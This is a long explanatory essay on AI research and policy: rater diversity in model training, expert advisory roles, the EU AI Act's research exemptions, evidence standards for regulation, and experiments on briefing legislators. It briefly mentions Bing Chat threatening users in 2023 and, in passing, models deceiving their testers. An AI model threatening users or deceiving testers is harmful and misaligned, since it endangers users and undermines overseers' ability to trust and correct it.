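Errors here are squared, and the spread is the variance of the predictions. Suppose the true score is 100 and two programs predict 90 and 106. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each prediction is 8 away from their mean of 98, so the spread is 64, and the squared error of the mean is 68 − 64 = 4. If both programs had predicted 90, the spread would be zero and averaging would leave the error at 100.

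Page concludes that diversity matters as much as ability in such cases, but the formula doesn't mean that more diversity is always better. Replacing the prediction of 106 with one of 150 raises the spread from 64 to 900. The average individual error rises even more, from 68 to 1,300, so the error of the averaged prediction goes up from 4 to 400. Cross-gender averaging worked in the trial because the women's predictions were about as accurate as the men's. Mixed teams get this benefit only if they average their members' predictions rather than pick one member's program and discard the others.

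The VentureBeat headline about the trial, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts the article's text, which reports that individuals were about equally biased.

### Training models on different people's ratings

AI companies shape their models partly by having people rate answers and then training the models to produce answers that score well. Changing the raters could therefore change the product directly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which researchers can use to study this, covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. The project gave them no instructions on what makes an answer good, encouraged them to raise controversial topics and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Researchers can use the data to see who disagrees with whom,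 but they would have to train models on it to show that the disagreement affects the models.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender. They estimated that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These figures come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 out of 1 among women, and the same among men.

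The team then trained seven models on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings per group, and had another AI model score the results.

| Comparison | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | 4.9 points more emotionally aware |
| White instead of Black raters | 4.6 points more emotionally aware |
| Female instead of male raters | 3.5 points less toxic |
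| Keeping every rating instead of the majority view | 8.4 points less toxic |
| Keeping every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 20.3 points less toxic |

The raters' backgrounds changed the models by amounts that are unlikely to be due to chance, though sometimes in a surprising direction. Conservatives saw more emotional awareness in the original answers than liberals did, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Models may learn more from stricter raters. Women were stricter about toxicity and liberals about emotional awareness, and in both cases the stricter group's models scored better. Alternatively, the AI judge may favour the kinds of answers that liberal and White raters prefer. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against human experts and found 85 per cent agreement, but the experts may have had the same preferences.

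How the team handled disagreement had a larger effect than who the raters were. The amount of data could explain part of this, because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, so training only on unanimous ratings meant discarding most of the data. It can't explain all of it, because averaging the ratings also leaves one per answer, and that worked almost as well as keeping them all. A company could therefore recruit a perfectly representative set of raters and still lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

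### From set tasks to research agendas

In these experiments, each person works alone for a short time on a question that someone else has set. Maths predictions have a correct answer, and toxicity ratings at least have an agreed scale. People setting a research agenda have to choose the question, usually after long argument among colleagues, reviewers and funders, and it may take ten years to learn whether the choice was good. Policy advice involves still more people. An effect of 3 to 5 points on a chatbot's tone therefore can't be used to estimate how a different membership would change a safety institute's priorities. The effect on priorities could be smaller, because funders limit what anyone can study, or larger, because an open question leaves more room for personal experience.

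There may be no comparable experiment on AI research agendas or policy advice. A foundation could run one by sending the same applications to review panels of different make-up, assigned at random, and comparing what the panels chose to fund.

The closest evidence from outside AI comes from Indian village councils. India reserves a third of council leaderships for women, and officials in parts of the country rotated the reserved posts among councils effectively at random. The economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and found that those with reserved posts invested more in drinking water, which women had asked for more often than men. The leaders' gender therefore changed policy, but these leaders controlled a budget and lived among the people concerned, whereas most AI advisers do neither.

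### Expertise, incentives and participation

The same evidence can also support the view that demographics may not matter much. In the trial by Cowgill and colleagues, better data would have done more to reduce bias in the software than changing the staff. A safety team rewarded for meeting a launch date will be under pressure to approve the product, whatever its members' backgrounds. Where skill carries over from one problem to the next, passing over experts for the sake of variety weakens the team's work. Employers can often hire for both expertise and variety, but not when very few people have the necessary training.

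Instead of changing its workforce, an organisation can involve affected people by paying them to rate a model, interviewing them, or giving a panel of them a vote on a design. This reaches people who would never apply for a job in AI, and no single employee has to speak for millions. That matters because, as Moreira and colleagues found, prominent women in AI often have different views from women in the general public.

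Recent results are discouraging for developers who may hope to save money by having a language model stand in for the affected people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked 11 models to judge texts as a member of a given group would. In the versions trained to follow instructions, this prompt brought judgements closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of women and of Black and Asian people, especially on what counts as offensive. The versions without that training moved closer to every group. Training a model for a particular country doesn't reliably help either. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scored how well models reproduce a population's survey answers, and found that training for Germany improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons within Germany.

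Consulting real people has limits too, because whoever organises it usually sets the questions. The raters recruited by Ali and colleagues could mark an answer as toxic, but they could not suggest a sixth quality to rate or object to the whole product. An employee can do both at the first planning meeting, if colleagues listen. Participants can gain the same power if the organisation involves them before settling the plan and commits in advance to acting on what they decide.

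## Arguments for and against researchers engaging with policymakers

Researchers can take part in public decisions by answering an official's technical question or by campaigning for a law, and many people who object to the campaigning don't mind researchers answering questions. The American political scientist Roger Pielke separated these activities in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, and much of the later debate about scientific advice uses his terms. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles for experts. The AI examples here are invented.

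| Role | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of policy | A researcher studies how a language model stores facts and leaves others to find a use for the result |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from decision-makers | An official asks how often a hidden mark in AI-made images survives cropping, and an engineer tests it |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | A professor campaigns for a law that requires a licence to train the largest models |
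| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the range of options | A committee shows a parliament four ways to decide which developers a law should cover, with the drawbacks of each |

Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists the available flights without telling customers where to go. He doesn't rank the roles, and he considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. But he warns against a fifth role, the stealth issue advocate, who presents a political preference as a scientific finding. The professor in the table would become one by telling the parliament that "the science" requires a licence. Research might show that larger models have more dangerous abilities, but it can't show how much danger justifies a licence.

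An expert's right role depends on the question. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so an expert only has to say where it is heading. On abortion, people disagree about values, so more facts won't settle the matter. AI policy includes both kinds of question. Pielke thinks one person can rarely act as arbiter or broker on a heated subject, and that committees do it better. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, which both avoid recommendations, are attempts to fill these roles by committee.

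The roles also reflect different ideas of democracy, according to a review in American Scientist. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, scientists use their knowledge to support an interest group, like any other advocate. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts set out the options so that others can choose. Researchers who agree about the risks of AI may therefore still disagree about whether to campaign.

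It is hard to tell which role someone is playing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities 2.4 times as many. The paper classed civil society groups as honest brokers because they cited many kinds of source, universities as closer to science arbiters because their citations concentrated on research, and businesses as issue advocates.

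But the number of sources a comment cites only shows how well documented it is. A campaign group can use research, statutes and news reports to support a single demand, without leaving other policy options open. Tran and colleagues write that civil society groups seem to draw on whatever sources support their position, which is how advocates behave. They did not record which policies the comments favoured, so their data can't show how many of the commenters were honest brokers.

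### What officials lose when researchers stay away

AI laws often contain technical terms that somebody has to define. For example, the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art". Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that researchers have not agreed on which tests meet this standard. Without researchers' help, officials have to guess or ask the companies whose models they regulate.

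Advice is also more useful early in policymaking. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares American state policy with research on how people use computers, reports a criticism that researchers in that field tend to mobilise only once harm is evident. The paper urges them to engage now, while states are still setting their agendas.

Companies will engage with policymakers whether or not researchers do. Businesses were the largest group of commenters in the American data, with 709 of the 2,664 comments. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, although some critics of the industry had feared that companies would overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Universities and civil society groups supplied almost two thirds of the research that organisations cited. If these two groups had stayed silent, officials would still have received the companies' opinions,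 but without most of that research.

Researchers compete with companies on the most equal terms in written comments, because anyone can send one. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. The evidence from comments therefore probably understates the effect of researchers' absence from those other channels.

### A research exemption that may not cover publishing

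Rules can also go wrong because the people writing them don't know how researchers work. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2026, first released in 2025), Wernick and Meding argue that this happened in the EU.

Suppose a university team builds a system that ranks job applications, in order to study whether it treats women unfairly. The AI Act classes systems for hiring as high-risk. But the Act does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so the system is exempt as long as the team uses it only in its own laboratory. The team then writes a conference paper and, as the major conferences encourage, puts the system online for anyone to download.

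The Act distinguishes between "putting into service", which means supplying a system for its first use, and "placing on the market", which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The research exemption mentions only putting into service. Wernick and Meding argue that a download can count as placing on the market, even if it is free, because the Act doesn't require payment. Two other exemptions don't help the team, because one covers research and development only until the system reaches the market, and the other, for open-source software, excludes high-risk systems.

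If this reading is right, the team has the same duties as a company. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data and protect the system against attacks. Fines for breaking these rules run up to €15 million.

The argument is weakest in its reading of the word "market". The Act defines making a system available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". EU guidance on product law does not treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial, and the European Commission has said that the Act doesn't apply to research before a system is marketed. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities, so a narrow reading of "commercial" would defeat its purpose. Their reply shows that a public body can have duties under the Act, but it doesn't show that a professor who uploads code is engaged in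 a commercial activity.

There is no case law on the question, and Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to prioritize universities. They worry more that university lawyers who can't tell what the Act allows may advise researchers not to publish.

Researchers' absence only partly explains the problem. The Commission did not review the effects on academic research before proposing the Act, and early drafts had no research exemption. Academics criticised the omission and lawmakers later added exemptions, so engagement may well have helped. But the final text still did not account for a common practice among machine learning researchers. The case supports involving people who know the work in detail, which is a narrower lesson than that more researchers should engage.

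There is still time to correct the rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promises to prioritise guidance on the research exemptions, and singles out medicines and medical devices, where people had asked for clarity. Machine learning researchers who want similar guidance for conference papers will probably have to ask for it.

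### Bommasani's proposal for NeurIPS

Researchers who write to officials individually may give contradictory advice. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, therefore wants researchers to work out what they can say collectively. He divides scientists' contribution to policy into three tasks: generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus.

If ten teams test whether a safety filter withstands attacks, their experiments generate evidence. A reviewer synthesises that evidence by collecting the results, finding that the filter failed in seven of the ten experiments, and explaining how the tests differed. If the teams then meet and agree on which test a regulator should rely on, they form a consensus.

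Bommasani thinks many institutions produce evidence about AI, though evidence on some important questions, such as what people use AI models for, remains scarce. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis of this evidence. But he found no established process for forming a consensus, and argues that NeurIPS should provide one. NeurIPS is the largest of the main AI conferences, drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and has a reputation that officials might respect. The UN has set up a scientific panel since he wrote, but its task is also mainly to summarise research, so the gap may still exist.

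He proposes three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special category of papers on why studies conflict, and conference debates on disputed questions, with surveys of researchers before and after. He would start with questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge, such as which developers a law should cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Computing power is fairly easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk, while data on how people use a model are a better guide but harder to obtain. Researchers could at least agree on how to weigh these drawbacks.

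His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from which he draws lessons under three headings.

- **Legitimacy.** Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors with an eye to expertise, region, gender and discipline. The authors argue until they agree, instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges and may set out rival interpretations.
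- **Credibility.** Outsiders review the drafts several times, and authors must declare conflicts of interest.
- **Impact.** The reports inform policy without prescribing it. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

The last of these lessons is hard to transfer. Governments find it difficult to ignore a summary they have approved, but none of the trials at NeurIPS gives them a role. A consensus among conference attendees might satisfy researchers but have little effect on anyone else. The IPCC's neutrality is also in dispute. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke himself accuses the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy.

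Many researchers would object that the field is too divided to engage with policymakers. Some experts expected AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people with opposing forecasts can still agree on how to measure something or on what evidence would change their minds. For instance, researchers who disagree about the risk of extinction could all want better tests of whether a model helps people make weapons.

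This answer works well for tests and thresholds but poorly for the most extreme risks. Bommasani acknowledges a criticism by Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. In AI, experts also disagree most about the extreme outcomes. A consensus report could therefore give the least coverage to the dangers that most worry the AI safety community, and officials might take that lack of coverage as reassurance.

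### Authority over values

A chemist can tell a city how much lead is in its water but has no special authority on whether to spend money on new pipes or on schools. *The Technocrat's Dilemma*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that policy cannot itself be scientific, because it rests on values that citizens of a democracy should debate. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people will always disagree about who the experts are, so expertise gives nobody a right to rule. In AI, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, complains that American officials already defer too much to technologists. At one Senate hearing, most proposals were about recruiting more computer scientists into government.

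Researchers only give advice, which elected politicians can ignore. Bommasani also tries to keep to questions of fact, such as which tests to trust, and leaves aside whether governments should regulate AI at all. But facts and values are hard to separate when choosing what to test. A committee that spends its year working on tests of whether AI helps with biological weapons, and none of it on tests for unfair hiring, has judged which harm matters more.

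*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from 4S, a society for the social study of science, offers an alternative: the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who accepts that all analysis serves some interests more than others but tries to help solve a shared problem instead of narrowing the choice. This approach is more candid than claiming neutrality, but it gives a busy official no way to distinguish a thoughtful partisan from an ordinary lobbyist. Nobody seems to have a reliable way to detect how far advisers' values have shaped the options they present.

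### Trust and party politics

The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* warns that scientists who become politically visible risk undermining their own authority. Pielke is particularly concerned about official advisory bodies, which he thinks sometimes slip into advocacy and may lose their legitimacy. If the public comes to see AI safety as one party's cause, a change of government could end years of work.

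The usual reply is that researchers should be open about their role. A professor who says "I favour a licence, and here is why" lets listeners take her views into account. A stealth advocate who is found out damages colleagues' credibility as well as their own. Openness may not be enough, since some listeners will distrust anyone who takes the other side. Experiments are needed to establish how much advocacy reduces trust, because Pielke's framework and the Breakthrough Institute's warning cannot.

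Staying silent may not keep research out of party politics, because politicians seem to use research selectively whether or not its authors campaign. Alexander Furnas and colleagues found that American congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different studies. Only 5 per cent of the cited papers had citations from both sides. The result covers science in general and doesn't show why the parties differ.

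AI has already become more political internationally. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address the full range of AI's risks. Two years later in Paris, her successor, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Bommasani uses this contrast to argue that scientists need a forum away from such meetings. The contrast also shows that scientists have little control over whether their subject becomes partisan.

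### Who the researchers are and who pays them

When researchers engage more with policymakers, a group that doesn't resemble the public gains influence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that researchers' backgrounds affect which problems get studied. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, but in India caste, religion and language also matter a great deal. An official who relies on Western studies may hear nothing about caste discrimination. Internet Policy Review's *Regulating AI without the people* similarly argues that technical experts dominate AI policymaking in Europe and that affected communities have few chances to contribute or object.

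If the researchers left, however, companies would be better placed to replace them than those communities would. A government can instead invite more people, and researchers can say where their own knowledge ends. In the surveys, experts and the public share many worries, but researchers expect much larger benefits. So researchers' advice on how a system fails is probably a better guide for the public than their view of whether it is worth having.

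The objection does count against giving any one group of researchers a privileged position. Bommasani calls NeurIPS inclusive because scientists can easily take part, and suggests online participation for those who can't get visas. Online participation would make the conference more representative of AI researchers, but not of the people AI affects.

Industry funding is a separate problem. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for AI research with the tobacco industry's support for health research. They found that most of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had at some point received money from such companies or worked for them. Even if funding doesn't change researchers' conclusions, it can influence which questions they ask.

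Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on the industry for money and that companies are well represented among its leaders. He believes it can manage these ties in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That comparison is too optimistic, because a conference can't replace its main sponsors as easily as an editor can replace a reviewer who works for the author's company. Disclosing industry ties helps readers judge advice, but it doesn't supply independent experts when most experts have such ties.

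Universities have interests too. In the American comments, 40 per cent of the research that universities cited came from their own institution, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. A large university publishes far more than most companies, which explains some of the difference, and people often write to regulators about subjects they have studied. But a grant-funded centre also has an interest in recommending more research of the kind it does.

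### Warnings that may speed up a race

Researchers who warn a government that AI could give its owner decisive power may instead encourage it to seek that power. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, argued that even talk of an AI race could encourage countries and companies to cut corners on safety. Warnings about AI may also have sped up its development before. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in highly capable AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

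Altman had reasons to tease Yudkowsky, a critic, and Yudkowsky's influence came through his writing rather than through briefing officials. Governments and investors now know much about AI's potential, so they should learn less from another warning than they would have in 2010. Researchers can also choose what to emphasise. A briefing on how a model deceives its testers gives a rival less reason to want the model than a briefing on its military uses.

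None of this shows that warnings do more good than harm overall, and this objection has the least satisfactory answer of them all. Answering it would require knowing how fast governments and companies would have moved without the warnings, and there is no good way to estimate that.

### Time and skill

Pielke thinks that experts should learn about politics well before they take part in it, just as they expect politicians to learn some science. Few AI researchers have done so. Bommasani observes that most have never worked to build a consensus, and that even the International AI Safety Report, which only synthesises evidence, takes more than a hundred people many months to produce.

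Academic careers offer little reward for engaging with policymakers. Survey articles, which officials may find more useful than single results, have less prestige in AI than new findings. *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research* (Tran, Liu and Nguyen, 2026) found that papers' engagement with policy varied with where they were published, and suggests that academic incentives favour technical novelty. It covered only research on using AI to teach social and emotional skills. The pattern could also arise because authors interested in policy submit to journals that welcome it.

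Division of labour answers much of this objection. Pielke's system needs people in all four roles, so a researcher who dislikes politics can keep to research while a colleague who understands both talks to officials. The shortage of experienced governance staff suggests that such colleagues are scarce. Meetings also take time from their research, and nobody appears to have measured how much research is lost as a result.

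### How much evidence to demand before acting

Researchers who do engage disagree about what to tell officials when the evidence is thin. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 other academics argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. A ban or licensing system based on a wrong guess can be costly and hard to reverse. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced models, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

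Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that a high standard of evidence can delay needed rules, partly because the available evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Subtle bias is harder to measure than open insults, so researchers know less about it. Some disasters also happen without a clear warning in the record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

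Tobacco and fossil fuel companies have exploited such gaps before, calling for more research while evidence of harm accumulated. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. Readers should have been told about those ties, though they don't make the argument wrong. The same 17 people and three others returned to the subject in 2025 and listed several authors' business interests.

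Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutritional information on food. Because process rules produce evidence, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a reason to postpone substantive rules.

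Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this second kind, including registers of advanced models, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They judged in February 2025 that the EU fully met nine of the 15 and partly met five, while the United States fully met one, by having a government institute for AI safety. They answer the complaint that such rules would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

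The two camps are closer on these points than their titles suggest. Both want governments to help produce evidence instead of waiting for it, and both accept that demands for proof have served as an excuse for delay. The 2024 article itself called for a register, monitoring and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no specific role in these. By 2025 Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models. Both sides also ask for more evidence before a government restricts what developers may do. Some of the disagreement may come from the term "evidence-based" policy. Comments on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) showed that readers were confused about how such policy relates to policy that generates evidence.

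They still differ over restrictions on dangers that nobody has yet observed. Suppose tests suggest but don't prove that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the 2024 article's standard, the government would need strong evidence before banning the release. Casper and colleagues say that limited understanding is a legitimate but "not necessarily decisive" reason to wait, and they don't explain what would decide the matter. Officials could learn that the model exists from a register and learn more about the danger from a risk assessment, but they would still have to choose how much risk to accept.

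Process rules also have greater drawbacks than Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They say the main drawback of a registration threshold is some unintended paperwork for certain companies. If Wernick and Meding are right about the AI Act, documentation duties can also fall on a university team that shares its system with other scientists. If such a team decides not to publish, officials have less evidence. Casper and colleagues aim most of their rules at the most advanced systems, which few universities could afford to build, so the effect on university teams would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold.

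## Experiments and case reports on what engagement achieves

The case for briefing officials depends partly on whether briefings change anything. A few experiments have tested this by randomly choosing which legislators receive information or help, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to that information or help. Only one of the experiments described here was about AI.

### Emails to state legislators

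Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes American state legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, inviting each to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each of the three types had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

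Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance. Engagement was 28 per cent higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34 per cent higher with stories. They conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), an article about the experiment, adds that this held regardless of party.

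These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. If each of the three types of email went to about 2,400 offices and 5 per cent of the control group engaged, 120 control offices would have engaged, and stories would have added about 41. The control emails also linked only to the think tank's website, while the others offered a story or a fact sheet. Some of the extra clicks may have come simply from offering a more interesting link.

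Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states with less experience with AI legislation. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need outside information most but are the hardest to reach by email.

A legislator who opens a story about a wrongful arrest may still vote against limits on facial recognition. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Stories about AI could attract legislators' attention and still lose their votes for the policies the stories are meant to promote.

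The experiment is also five years old and predates ChatGPT, which made AI a prominent political issue. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, describe early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examine how parties came to divide over it. An email that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 might not do so now. However, Schiff and Schiff registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that worked.

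### Pairing researchers with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial in the US Congress that offered much more than an email. The trial, on policy for children and families, randomised 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers in 2019.

Programme staff first asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They recruited researchers with the right expertise, trained them in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow, and arranged meetings. An office could then request a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The control offices received publicly available research material, and the control researchers took a conventional training course.

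Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which mentioned research evidence. The programme did not make offices more likely to introduce bills on children and families, but it made them more likely to introduce one that mentioned research, by 23.3 per cent according to Crowley and colleagues. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced a bill that mentioned research. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the programme led about 6 more offices to introduce such a bill if 23.3 per cent is a relative difference, or about 11 more if it is a difference in percentage points.

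The trial also included a survey of how much congressional staff valued three uses of research: understanding an issue, deciding what to do about it, and defending or attacking an existing proposal. Staff in the assisted offices valued the first use 7 per cent more than the control group did, with no clear difference on the other two. This is modest evidence, because three independent tests with no real effect have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. People who have just received free help from researchers may also be inclined to speak well of research.

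The programme's main effect on the researchers was to keep them engaging with policymakers. Engagement fell significantly in the control group but not among participants, who also learned more about the lobbying rules.

These findings do not show that engagement changed any law. Crowley and colleagues counted a bill as using research if it met any of several criteria. One criterion was a call for further studies, so a bill could qualify without using any existing evidence. Crowley and Scott (2023) themselves stress in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* that the quality of research terms matters as well as their presence, and they separately examine bills that name a study design, such as a randomised trial. The trial aimed to get more evidence into bills rather than to get more bills enacted, and it measured bills that offices introduced,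 most of which never pass in Congress.

The trial's method should carry over to AI better than its numerical results. Asking an office what it needs before sending an expert is sensible on any subject, and so is training researchers who have never met a politician. But child policy has decades of trials and long-term studies to draw on, whereas AI researchers still disagree about how to test a model. Large AI companies also brief the same offices, and the researchers in the trial faced nothing comparable. Only 14 per cent of the researchers who volunteered were men, nearly the reverse of AE Studio's sample of alignment researchers.

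### Information and public support for a bill

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments that came closer to measuring political decisions. Lobbyists gave state legislators factual information about real bills and budget items. The researchers then checked whether the legislators publicly supported these by co-sponsoring a bill or posting on Twitter.

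| Year and state | Who gave the information | Measure of support | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, southern | Citizen advocate | Co-sponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, southern | Legislative staffer | Co-sponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2016, northern | College lobbyist | Tweet about education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, northern | College lobbyist | Tweet about education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
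| 2018, northern | Trade association president | Tweet about student aid | 0% | 0% |

The lobbyists had no detectable effect. In the southern state, the advocate was a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefing to other legislators and did better, but much of his apparent advantage was luck, because the bills he briefed them on happened to be more popular. After adjusting for that, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer's briefings raised support by 4 percentage points.

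The Twitter results are weak evidence either way, because they rest on six tweets against three in 2016 and seven against five in 2017 and could easily miss a small effect. Comparing the advocate with the staffer is more useful to AI researchers, since it suggests that the same facts persuade legislators less from someone with a cause. Legislators might treat a university scientist who answers questions like the staffer and a campaigner like the advocate, but nobody has run this experiment on AI.

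Co-sponsorship is a better guide than clicks to whether a bill will pass. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American state legislation, found that AI bills with more co-sponsors were more likely to pass. Bills were also more likely to pass if their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor, which briefings can't change. Popular bills also attract co-sponsors, so adding a co-sponsor doesn't necessarily improve a bill's chances.

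### Briefings on extinction risk

Accounts by people who brief politicians about AI contain details that experiments leave out, but they have no control group. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Akash and hath), a LessWrong dialogue, Akash Wasil describes 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He was then working on governance at the Center for AI Safety and had little policy experience. Before the meetings, he consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most of those he asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent figure told him not to go.

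He got the meetings by emailing staff who covered technology. They asked what a large language model is, how many companies build the most advanced ones, what to do about deepfakes, and how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked whether he had a draft bill, but he did not. About a tenth of the offices were considering introducing their own legislation or taking a leading part in someone else's.

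Wasil thought the meetings went well but warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some sent him drafts or introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with a bill. He put several of his contacts in touch with the founder of the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group, and helped the group draft legislation. It closed in 2025 for lack of money.

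In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a reader who had gone to Washington in 2018 thought many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen. He agreed with Wasil in valuing the relationships more than the raised awareness. Wasil guessed that helping to draft the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk did over a hundred times more good than many other things he does.

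Other campaigners later used that sentence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's work for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Between late 2024 and May 2025 she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, roughly a third each from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. She found that asserting a risk of extinction put the burden of proof on her, so she showed them the 2023 statement and its list of famous signatories instead.

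Four in five of the parliamentarians were only slightly familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Some suspected technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. One was confident that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, and a staffer dismissed ChatGPT as "only good for chicken recipes". Others doubted that governments could control AI after failing to control social media.

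One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the extinction risk and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. Public backing is stronger evidence of support than a polite conversation, because it can hurt politicians politically. But lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so the same share can't be expected of Parliament as a whole.

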